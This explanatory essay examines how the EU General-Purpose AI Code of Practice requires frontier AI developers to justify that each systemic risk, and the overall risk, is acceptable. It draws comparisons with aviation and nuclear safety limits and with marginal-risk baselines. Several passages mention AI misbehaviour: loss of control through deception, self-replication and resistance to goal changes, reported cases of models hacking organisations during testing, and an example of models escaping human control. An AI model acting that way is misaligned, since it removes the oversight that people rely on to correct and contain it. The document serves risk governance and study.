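# Justifying that a frontier AI model's systemic risks are acceptable, one by one and in total

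## What must a developer show before calling a model's risks acceptable?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is usually a large language model that can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer, and other companies build products on it. This breadth also makes it dangerous. A model that helps a biologist plan an experiment may also help someone plan a weapon, and one that finds security holes for a software company can also find them for a criminal. No developer can remove these dangers entirely and still offer a useful model, so each developer has to decide how much danger is acceptable, and regulators now expect it to justify that decision.

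In the European Union, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out what a developer must show before calling a model's risks acceptable. The Code helps companies comply with the EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Safety and Security chapter, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in full in *Code of Practice*, covers only the most advanced models. Developers who sign up to it must justify concluding that each large-scale risk from a model is acceptable and that the risks taken together are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes well beyond current industry practice. The chapter gives developers a fairly full procedure for justifying the first conclusion but almost none for the second.

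### Risk, systemic risk and residual risk

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Beyond knowing what its model can do, a developer therefore needs some idea of how likely a person, or the model itself, is to use that ability to cause harm, and how severe the harm would be.

Systemic risk is a narrower notion. Under Article 3(65), which Zacherl reproduces alongside the Code, a risk must meet three conditions to be systemic. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through its reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain,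 which includes the many companies and products that depend on the model. On a literal reading, the definition excludes any harm that a much weaker model could cause just as easily.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years and urged the European Commission to keep the obligations focused on frontier models.

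Every developer that follows the chapter must examine four systemic risks, which Appendix 1.4 of the Code specifies:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm*: the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for someone who wants to make or use such a weapon, or by increasing the damage that person could do.
- *Loss of control*: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and the autonomous building of further AI systems.
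- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities or the writing of code that exploits them.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who take high-stakes decisions.

The list is a minimum. Developers must also search for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to economic security, risks from the concentration of power, and risks to non-human welfare. The total therefore has no fixed set of risks, and two developers with similar models could add up different ones.

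Each risk also depends on which version of the model the developer is assessing. A model may be able to give expert help with a pathogen when skilled testers remove its restrictions and push it to perform as well as it can. The version on sale refuses such requests, has filters that screen inputs and outputs, and runs on servers that the company monitors. The risk left with such safeguards in place is the residual risk. Measure 7.3 of the Code requires developers to report a comparison of the risks with safeguards implemented and the risks with the model's abilities fully drawn out. Readers can then see how much the claim to safety depends on the safeguards. A broken filter changes little if the model lacks a dangerous ability, but if the filter is what keeps the risk down, the developer's argument depends mainly on how often the filter fails.

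### From an estimate to a decision

Once a developer has identified a systemic risk, Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, using methods that are at least state of the art. The developer may choose the form of the estimate, which could be a probability distribution, a range of percentages against a range of damage in euros, a matrix entry such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a single word such as "moderate".

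Measure 4.1 then turns from the size of the risk to its acceptability, and it takes the developer through three steps.

The developer first defines risk tiers for judging whether each identified risk is acceptable. These tiers, which many developers call capability thresholds, describe levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. They must be measurable, and the current model must not yet have reached at least one of them, so that the developer sets a limit before a model reaches it. The developer may also include the model's behavioural tendencies or estimates of risk in a tier. Where tiers do not suit a risk, the developer may use another acceptance criterion, except for the four specified risks. The developer chooses how much risk is acceptable, since the Code sets no numerical limit.

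The second step is to describe how the developer will use the tiers, or other criteria, to determine whether each identified risk and the "overall systemic risk" are acceptable. Without this step, a company could define a model as "high" in cyber offence once it can break into a well-defended network unaided, but not decide whether a "high" model may go on sale.

In the third step, the developer justifies how this use of its criteria *ensures* that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. To do this, it has to argue that a model which passes its thresholds really has acceptable risks. Showing that it followed the thresholds correctly is not enough, because a developer could then meet the requirement by setting its tiers absurdly high and passing every test.

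These three steps belong in the developer's Safety and Security Framework, a general document that describes how the company manages systemic risk. For each model, the developer then applies the criteria and adds a safety margin to allow for error and change in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards.

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, developers may proceed with further development, use or release of a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code's definition of use includes use by the company itself, so a developer must make this determination even for a model it keeps in-house. If the risks are not acceptable, or foreseeably soon will not be, the developer must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole round of risk identification, analysis and judgement before going further.

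The developer explains its decision to proceed in a second document, the Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins. The report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the developer reached its decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it.

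The conditions under which the justification would fail are the most useful of these items to a sceptical reader. A developer that writes "this model is safe because our filters stop nearly all requests for help with weapons" must also state what would invalidate that claim, such as a widely shared method of getting past the filters, which the AI Office can then check for later. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Those grounds include one of the stated conditions coming true, a material change in the model's capabilities, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. The AI Office may let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the developer provides an interim report containing the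 justification without delay.

### An overall risk without a definition

Measure 3.4 requires a developer to estimate each systemic risk, but nothing in the chapter requires an estimate of the overall systemic risk. Measure 4.1 still requires the developer to decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, as well as each individual risk.

The phrase "overall systemic risk" occurs three times in the chapter that Zacherl reproduces, always in Measure 4.1. The glossary defines neither this phrase nor "acceptable", though it defines ordinary words such as "including" and "process". The closest it comes is the entry for "model", which covers all the versions that "in aggregate" constitute the model's systemic risks. This entry specifies which versions a developer must count, such as the one on sale and the one without safeguards, but not how to add a biological risk to a cyber risk. An appendix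 lists "compounding or cascading", meaning that one risk can set off another, among the features a systemic risk may have. Developers must consider such features when they look for risks, but no measure requires them to include the interaction in their final judgement.

The more natural reading of Measure 4.1 is that developers must judge the overall risk separately from the individual risks. They must apply their criteria "to each identified systemic risk", with a safety margin, to determine whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. This could also be read to mean that the overall risk is acceptable if every individual risk passes. But then the words about overall risk would add nothing, although the drafters put them into the describing step, the justifying step and the determination itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain-language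 summary without legal authority, also paraphrases the measure as a test of "individual and aggregate" risks.

On either reading, a developer must justify its claim that the overall risk is acceptable. Even if it treats the individual tests as sufficient, it must show why passing them ensures that the overall risk is acceptable. That depends on how the risks relate to one another, which the developer cannot establish by assessing each risk separately.

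Later guidance has done little to clarify how to judge overall systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended that the AI Office keep supplementing the Code with advice on how to comply. The European Commission updated its questions and answers on the Code on 20 July 2026, but the page neither defines overall systemic risk nor gives a method for judging it. Three days earlier, the Signatory Taskforce, in which companies that signed the Code meet the AI Office, discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' frameworks. These clauses allow a company to consider going further because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office insisted that companies use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This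 limits one way of justifying a risk as acceptable, but CADE's account does not cover how to combine several risks.

### The Code's legal force

Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, and the Code is one voluntary way to demonstrate that they do. The European Commission states in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for this. Signatories can expect less paperwork, and supervision that focuses on whether they follow the Code. Under the Code's own objectives, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

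The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the relevant one here. Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta must therefore still meet any obligations Article 55 imposes for its models, but it has not committed to determining under Measure 4.1 that their overall systemic risk is acceptable.

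For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. It can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations of a model, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, and fines reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply with the rules.

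Within weeks, the AI Office used the new powers to send its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself.

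AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that, in the days before enforcement began, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. By late November, the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Under Measure 7.6, a serious incident can oblige a signatory to update its justification, so these questions could lead the AI Office to examine the companies' arguments that their risks are acceptable. No public account of the requests so far shows the AI Office asking how a company judged the overall risk.

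### A hypothetical model

To illustrate the missing step, suppose that a developer wants to release a model with the four systemic risks that the Code specifies. For each risk, it has estimated the chance per year that the model causes a catastrophe of a fixed size with all safeguards in place. It has also decided to accept no single risk above 1 in 10,000 per year. All figures in this example are invented and do not describe a real model.

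| Systemic risk | Invented chance per year | Invented limit per year | Room below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.6 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 in 10,000 |
| Cyber offence | 0.8 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 in 10,000 |
| Loss of control | 0.5 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| Harmful manipulation | 0.4 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 in 10,000 |

This developer has done more than Measure 3.4 requires, since it could have simply rated each of the four risks "moderate". Under Measure 4.1, it would still need capability tiers for all four risks, and could use the numerical limit only in addition to them. It would also have to justify the limit and show that the room in the last column is a large enough safety margin, which is far from obvious for cyber offence.

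The invented case is also much simpler than any real one. Each estimate is a single number, whereas a real developer would have a wide range. Every catastrophe is equally severe, so nobody has to weigh a pandemic against a manipulated election. All four estimates cover the same year and the same version of the model.

Leaving the safety margin aside, each of the four risks passes its test. The Code does not set a test for the overall risk, but it requires the developer to choose one and justify the choice. The developer could take the largest of the four figures, or the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens, and compare it with the same limit of 1 in 10,000 or a different one.

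## Where does the limit for a single risk come from?

The developer in the invented example must justify its limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for each catastrophe. In older industries with rare disasters, regulators either set a maximum probability or make the operator keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far too much. AI developers mostly use other methods instead. They compare what people can do with a new model to what they could already do without it, and they define tiers of capability that trigger extra safeguards.

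### Fixed limits in aviation and nuclear power

Under US rules for large passenger aircraft, any catastrophic system failure must be "extremely improbable". In its guidance to manufacturers, the Federal Aviation Administration interprets this as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The limit applies separately to each type of failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, not to the aircraft as a whole. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure seems. This protects passengers if the probability estimate is wrong.

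The aviation limit for a single failure is based on accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they limited the probability of all catastrophic system failures together to one in ten million per flight hour. They then divided this evenly among an assumed hundred such failures, which gives one in a billion per flight hour for each. The limit therefore rests on a judgement that the existing level of safety was an acceptable minimum.

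Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two figures for each type of accident risk. The risk from a new nuclear plant should be no higher than the upper figure, the basic safety level. Once the risk is below the lower figure, the basic safety objective, inspectors generally stop pressing for improvements, although the operator's legal duty to reduce risk continues. For accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, the level is 1 in 100,000 per year and the objective is 1 in 10 million per year. For the risk that accidents at the site pose to any one person outside it, the level is 1 in 10,000 per year and the objective is 1 in 1 million per year. These accident figures guide inspectors and are not legal limits.

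A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for someone living near a nuclear plant therefore applies to the chance that this particular person dies, while the invented developer's limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to the chance of an entire catastrophe. If that catastrophe would kill at least 100 people, the developer's limit is ten times laxer than the basic safety level for a nuclear site.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung treat limits from other industries as precedents for AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The main advantage of a fixed limit is that an aircraft manufacturer cannot relax it just because a rival has become careless, and a regulator can hold every company to the same figure.

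The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to estimate the probability. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers combine the known failure rates of components, many of which have backups. AI developers have little comparable data. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), most risk estimates for frontier AI are qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from consulting experts. The Forum is an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also points out that AI developers worry more about deliberate misuse than aviation engineers do. Unlike a failing component, an attacker looks for the weakest point in a model's safeguards and tells others about it.

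AI also has no agreed unit of exposure comparable to the flight hour. If a limit applied to each conversation with a model, the tolerated number of catastrophes would grow with the number of users. If it applied to each model per year, a developer could increase the total risk it is allowed by releasing more models. Anyone who proposes a numerical limit for AI therefore has to specify the unit it applies to.

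### As low as reasonably practicable

An operator that has met a fixed limit has no further reason to improve. British safety law gives it one by requiring operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three regions. Its published figures for a member of the public are as follows.

| Region | Chance of death per year for one person | What the operator must do |
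|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until further reductions would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk at this level |

For workers, who benefit directly from the activity, the unacceptable region starts at 1 in 1,000 per year.

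The test of gross disproportion comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that the mine's owner could leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it required were grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. This favours safety more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, under which the owner could refuse a precaution if its costs were even slightly higher than its benefits.

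Suppose the invented developer applies this test to its cyber risk of 0.8 in 10,000 per year. An additional monitoring system would cost €50 million per year and lower the risk to 0.7 in 10,000. If the catastrophe would cause €1 trillion in damage, the system would prevent an average of €10 million in damage per year. All these figures are invented. A fixed limit would not require the system, because the risk is already below the developer's limit. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would not require it either, because it costs five times as much as the damage it prevents. Under ALARP, the answer depends on how much disproportion counts as gross. The Health and Safety Executive has no fixed multiple, but in its evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, it suggested a factor of about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones. The developer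 would have to buy the system at a factor of 10 but could leave it out at a factor of 2.

Koessler and colleagues discuss the three regions and the disproportion test in connection with AI. The scheme suits a field in which safeguards improve quickly, because a precaution that was impracticable last year may be practicable today. But it requires an upper limit from the start, as well as a second estimate, of how much each safeguard would reduce the risk. The developer would supply both estimates and the costs. If the developer may count lost revenue as a cost, almost any delay to a popular model will look disproportionate. ALARP also has little effect where nobody knows of a good safeguard, since a risk in the tolerable region then stays where it is.

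### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

People hacked companies and tried to make biological weapons long before language models existed. A developer that had to answer for all of this danger could never release anything, so developers usually assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. The absolute probability of a catastrophe is uncertain because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, but comparisons can still be meaningful (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). For example, a trial can show that novices do better at a task with a model than with a search engine, even if nobody knows how many would-be attackers there are.

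The method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) begins with a scenario in which nobody uses a language model. Analysts estimate each part of the scenario from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and an expert in the field reviews it. They can then calculate how much risk using language models adds. Loss of control over an AI model doesn't fit this method because it has no baseline without AI, so its marginal risk compared with a world without AI is the whole risk.

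Koessler and colleagues recommend stating limits on marginal risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths, so a limit of "no more than 5%" would allow much more harm where the baseline is already high. An absolute limit, such as an added chance of 1 in 10,000 per year, would be better, and the invented developer's limit takes this form.

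The developer must still choose the baseline. It could be the performance of people without AI, the state of the world in an earlier year, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice to two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by including only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

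The Frontier Model Forum's survey from the same year shows that companies used different baselines. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model, before safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. The same model could therefore have crossed a threshold at one company and stayed below it at another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still lists inconsistent baselines among the field's unsolved problems.

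#### How total risk can rise unnoticed

Alaga and Chen's main objection to post-AI baselines is that every model can look safe in comparison with the last one while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. In a hypothetical series of ten models, each adds 0.5 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyber-attack, and the limit on added risk is 1 in 10,000. Every model passes its developer's test if the test compares it with the previous model, yet after the tenth the yearly chance is 5 in 10,000 higher than at the start. If the tests instead compared each model with the world before the series began, the second model would reach the limit and the third would exceed it.

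A relative limit would be even worse. If each model may be 10% more dangerous than the one before, the risk can more than double after eight models and keep doubling after that. Raman and colleagues warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the overall risk from AI. They particularly object to developers justifying an open-weights release, in which anyone can download the model, by comparing it with their own previous open-weights release.

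Developers know about this problem, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". But the Forum also sees drawbacks in a fixed baseline. Threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a developer that holds to an old standard may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. The Forum doubts that developers could sustain such a standard without industry-wide or international rules. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to estimate over time, because nobody can observe what attackers would be doing today if AI had stopped improving in 2023.

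These are good reasons to revise a baseline occasionally, but they don't justify replacing it with each new release. A developer could compare its model with the models now available, to show what difference this release makes, and also with a fixed year, to show how far the risk has already risen. Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which baseline they use, to be more open about the factors behind the risk, and to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

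#### Comparing a model with a competitor's

The case for a post-AI baseline is most persuasive when another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because an attacker refused by one model can then use the other. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor released such a model, provided that OpenAI rigorously confirmed this had happened, judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change publicly, and remained more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's policy contained a similar clause at the time; the company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

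According to Williams and colleagues, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's dangerous model and can easily switch to it. Using both models together must also give them no extra help, but two models with different strengths may enable an attack that neither could support alone. The argument is weaker for accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, because a second careless company exposes more users. It is weakest for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

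The company would also need to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. Even a company's own model can be hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards before determining whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. A company relying on a rival's press releases knows far less about the rival's model than about its own, and has a commercial interest in concluding that the rival's safeguards are poor.

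Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Other industries do use comparisons, such as the European transport rule that a new system must be "globally at least as good" as existing ones. That rule keeps safety from getting worse because it compares a new system with the state of the art, whereas a competitor clause can let the least careful company set the standard for the others. This danger helps explain why the AI Office wanted companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

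*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that marginal risk has become an accepted way to justify unacceptable risks. One reply illustrates how misleading an accurate marginal figure can be. It supposes that three developers are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%, and if one developer stops, it falls to 96%. Each developer could truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points, even though it has an 80% chance of causing a disaster itself. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but the same arithmetic applies whenever several developers could each cause the same harm. A developer's marginal risk measures how much its withdrawal would reduce the total risk, which can be very little because the other developers are so dangerous.

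### The Code's "similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code, in the text that Zacherl reproduces, lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a systemic risk by comparing it with a "safe reference model". The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also have no other reason to believe that the risk is materially greater, and must leave a wide enough safety margin for gaps in its knowledge. A developer that meets these conditions is exempt from some of the usual duties, including independent external evaluation for that risk.

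These conditions prevent much of the drift that makes post-AI baselines dangerous. The new model must not be noticeably more capable than the reference, so the rule can't be used for a model that advances the frontier. A developer that wants to use another company's model as the reference needs all the information that a full assessment of that model would require, including its parameters, so a competitor's model will rarely qualify. A long chain of comparisons also seems impossible, because a reference model must have completed the full assessment unless it was released before the chapter's publication, and on a natural reading, a model that skipped parts of the assessment has not completed it. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped.

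The starting point is weaker, because a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody ever determined that its risks were acceptable, as long as the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think they weren't. For such models, "safe" largely means that nothing has gone visibly wrong so far. Benchmarks also don't measure the effects of wider use. A model that matches its reference in every test but costs a tenth as much may reach many more people, including attackers, and the developer would have to notice this separately.

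For security, the Code does accept a moving baseline. Commitment 6 requires developers to protect their models against theft, but it exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose parameters are publicly available for download. Whenever somebody publishes a stronger open model, the developers of weaker ones may reduce their protection. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But it applies whether or not the open model's own risks were acceptable.

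### From a tolerated probability to a capability tier

Developers need a reason for setting each capability tier that the Code requires at a particular level of ability. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving that level from a risk threshold, which is a direct limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a threshold might limit how much a model may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. The developer then works backwards to the level of ability that would breach the threshold.

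For the invented model's biological risk, the derivation could go as follows. All the probabilities and the number of groups are invented.

1. **Severity.** The developer decides that it wants to prevent biological attacks that kill more than 1,000 people. The UK's National Risk Register classes an event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic.
2. **Tolerated probability.** It accepts that the model may raise the chance of such an attack by at most 1 in 10,000 per year.
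3. **Scenario.** It assumes that 20 small groups without expert training attempt an attack each year. Without AI, each group has a 1 in 10 chance of mastering the laboratory work and then a 1 in 100,000 chance of overcoming all the other obstacles. This gives each group a 1 in a million chance of success.
4. **Capability.** The tolerated increase of 1 in 10,000, spread over 20 groups, is 5 in a million for each. A group's chance may therefore rise from 1 in a million to 6 in a million. If the model helps only with the laboratory work, it reaches this limit when it enables six in ten groups to master that work instead of one in ten. The developer sets its tier there.
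5. **Test.** The developer recruits novices, gives them a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, and measures how many succeed with a version of the model that has no safeguards.

If nine in ten novices succeed, the model has crossed the tier and, if released without safeguards, would add 1.6 in 10,000 to the yearly risk. The developer must then show that its safeguards reduce the effective success rate far enough. If they reduce it to four in ten, the added risk is 0.6 in 10,000, the biological risk assumed for this model in the earlier table.

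The example also shows why critics object that tiers measure ability and not harm. If 60 groups attempted an attack each year instead of 20, the developer would have to set the tier below three in ten, even though the model had not changed. The tier would also have to move if governments made the other obstacles harder to overcome, or if the model began to help with those too. A developer that set its tier years ago and has only re-tested the model since would miss all of these changes.

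Developers reply that they can test a model's abilities today, whereas estimates of harm are still too unreliable to base decisions on. The Frontier Model Forum notes that, unlike established industries with historical precedents, developers have only limited evidence about how a model might lead to extreme harm. Koessler and colleagues largely agree. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they think a company should use them to help set its capability thresholds and then base its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They argue that a risk estimate may inform a decision but should not determine it alone, and that estimates should play a more direct part if they become more reliable.

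This is a sensible division of labour, although it only moves the unreliable estimate to an earlier stage. The number of groups in the example was a guess, and the tier is only as reliable as that guess. Still, the developer makes the guess before it has a finished model and a launch date, and outsiders can examine each assumption separately. A developer that sets a tier without stating a tolerance has neither advantage, and it has no argument for why the tier lies where it does.

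A similar problem arises once a model has crossed a tier. The Frontier Model Forum separates the capability thresholds that call for closer scrutiny from a second threshold, for residual risk, which determines whether the developer may release the model with its safeguards in place. Developers tend to describe this second threshold in general terms. OpenAI assesses whether "safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk", and Amazon assesses whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Without a stated tolerance, two careful people at the same company could apply "sufficiently" differently.

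### Who may set the limit

At present, developers set their own limits. They know their models best, and they can change a tier within weeks when a new danger appears. But they are also deciding how much danger the public must bear, and they earn the revenue from a release while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that deciding which trade-offs between risks and benefits are acceptable ultimately requires public discussion and suitable governance, though developers can be open about their thresholds and decisions. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds and recommend that regulators start exploring the subject.

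British nuclear regulation is an example of how this can happen. The Sizewell B inquiry, which let members of the public question the plant's safety, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk for public discussion. The regulator did so in 1988, and had to explain its figures to people who might bear the risk. Its three regions grew out of that work. Nobody has yet carried out a similar public process for AI.

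A regulator could start by borrowing existing numbers, but they vary considerably. The Health and Safety Executive regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The basic safety level for nuclear accidents with 100 or more deaths is twenty times stricter. Both figures apply to a single site, whose neighbours can take part in an inquiry and whose worst accident mostly affects one region. A frontier model is available across much of the world, and the people it endangers may live in countries that have no say in its release. This is a reason to set a stricter limit than for a single factory, but it does not determine how much stricter the limit should be.

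AI developers have defined severity more fully than probability. The Frontier Model Forum describes catastrophic harm as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, but notes that developers share no standard definition. Developers usually don't say how often they would tolerate such an event, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores every provider below 25% on stating its risk tolerances in terms that outsiders can verify. The AI Office can demand a better justification under Measure 4.1. But without a figure of its own, it can only judge whether a developer's reasoning is consistent, and a developer could reason consistently from a very high risk tolerance.

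## How is the argument for one risk built?

Once a limit is set, such as 1 in 10,000 per year, the developer has to show that the risk from its model stays below it. To do so, it describes how the harm could happen, divides that description into steps, gathers evidence about each step, combines the evidence into an estimate, and compares the estimate with the limit. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s, but AI developers have no agreed procedure. Measure 3.3 of the Code requires state-of-the-art modelling of systemic risks, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

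### From a threat scenario to a verdict

A threat scenario is a short account of who causes the harm and how. For the biological risk, a small group might use the model to do laboratory work it otherwise couldn't, then release a pathogen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides such accounts into a hazard, an event and a consequence. Here the hazard is the model's ability in biology, the event is the release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Most tests of AI models measure only the hazard. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats test scores as inputs to a risk estimate.

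The developer turns the scenario into a risk model by assigning a quantity to each step. Engineers often use fault trees, which work backwards from a harm to the combinations of causes that could produce it, or event trees, which work forwards from a first event. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both.

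If several steps must all succeed, the developer multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If any one of several independent routes is enough, the developer multiplies the probabilities that each route fails and subtracts the result from one. As an example with invented figures, suppose an attacker has a 1.5% chance of tricking the model's filters and a 0.5% chance of reaching an unfiltered version through a stolen account. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.985 × 0.995), or about 2%.

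Evidence for these quantities can come from past incidents, tests of the model, trials with human participants or the judgement of experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must rely heavily on experts because past incidents are scarce. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also consults experts when it estimates the risks of power plants.

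The resulting estimate can be a range instead of a single number. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, each covering about an order of magnitude, because more precise figures would suggest knowledge that nobody has. This is a drawback when the estimate is close to the limit. For example, a band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would contain the invented biological risk of 0.6 in 10,000, and its upper end would equal the developer's limit. The developer could then claim that the risk is within the limit, but couldn't say by how much.

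Finally, the developer compares the estimate with its criterion. Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages, and the developer should have set the criterion in the first.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case gives the reasons for believing a risk model's estimate. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which 167 people died, and AI researchers have since adapted the idea.

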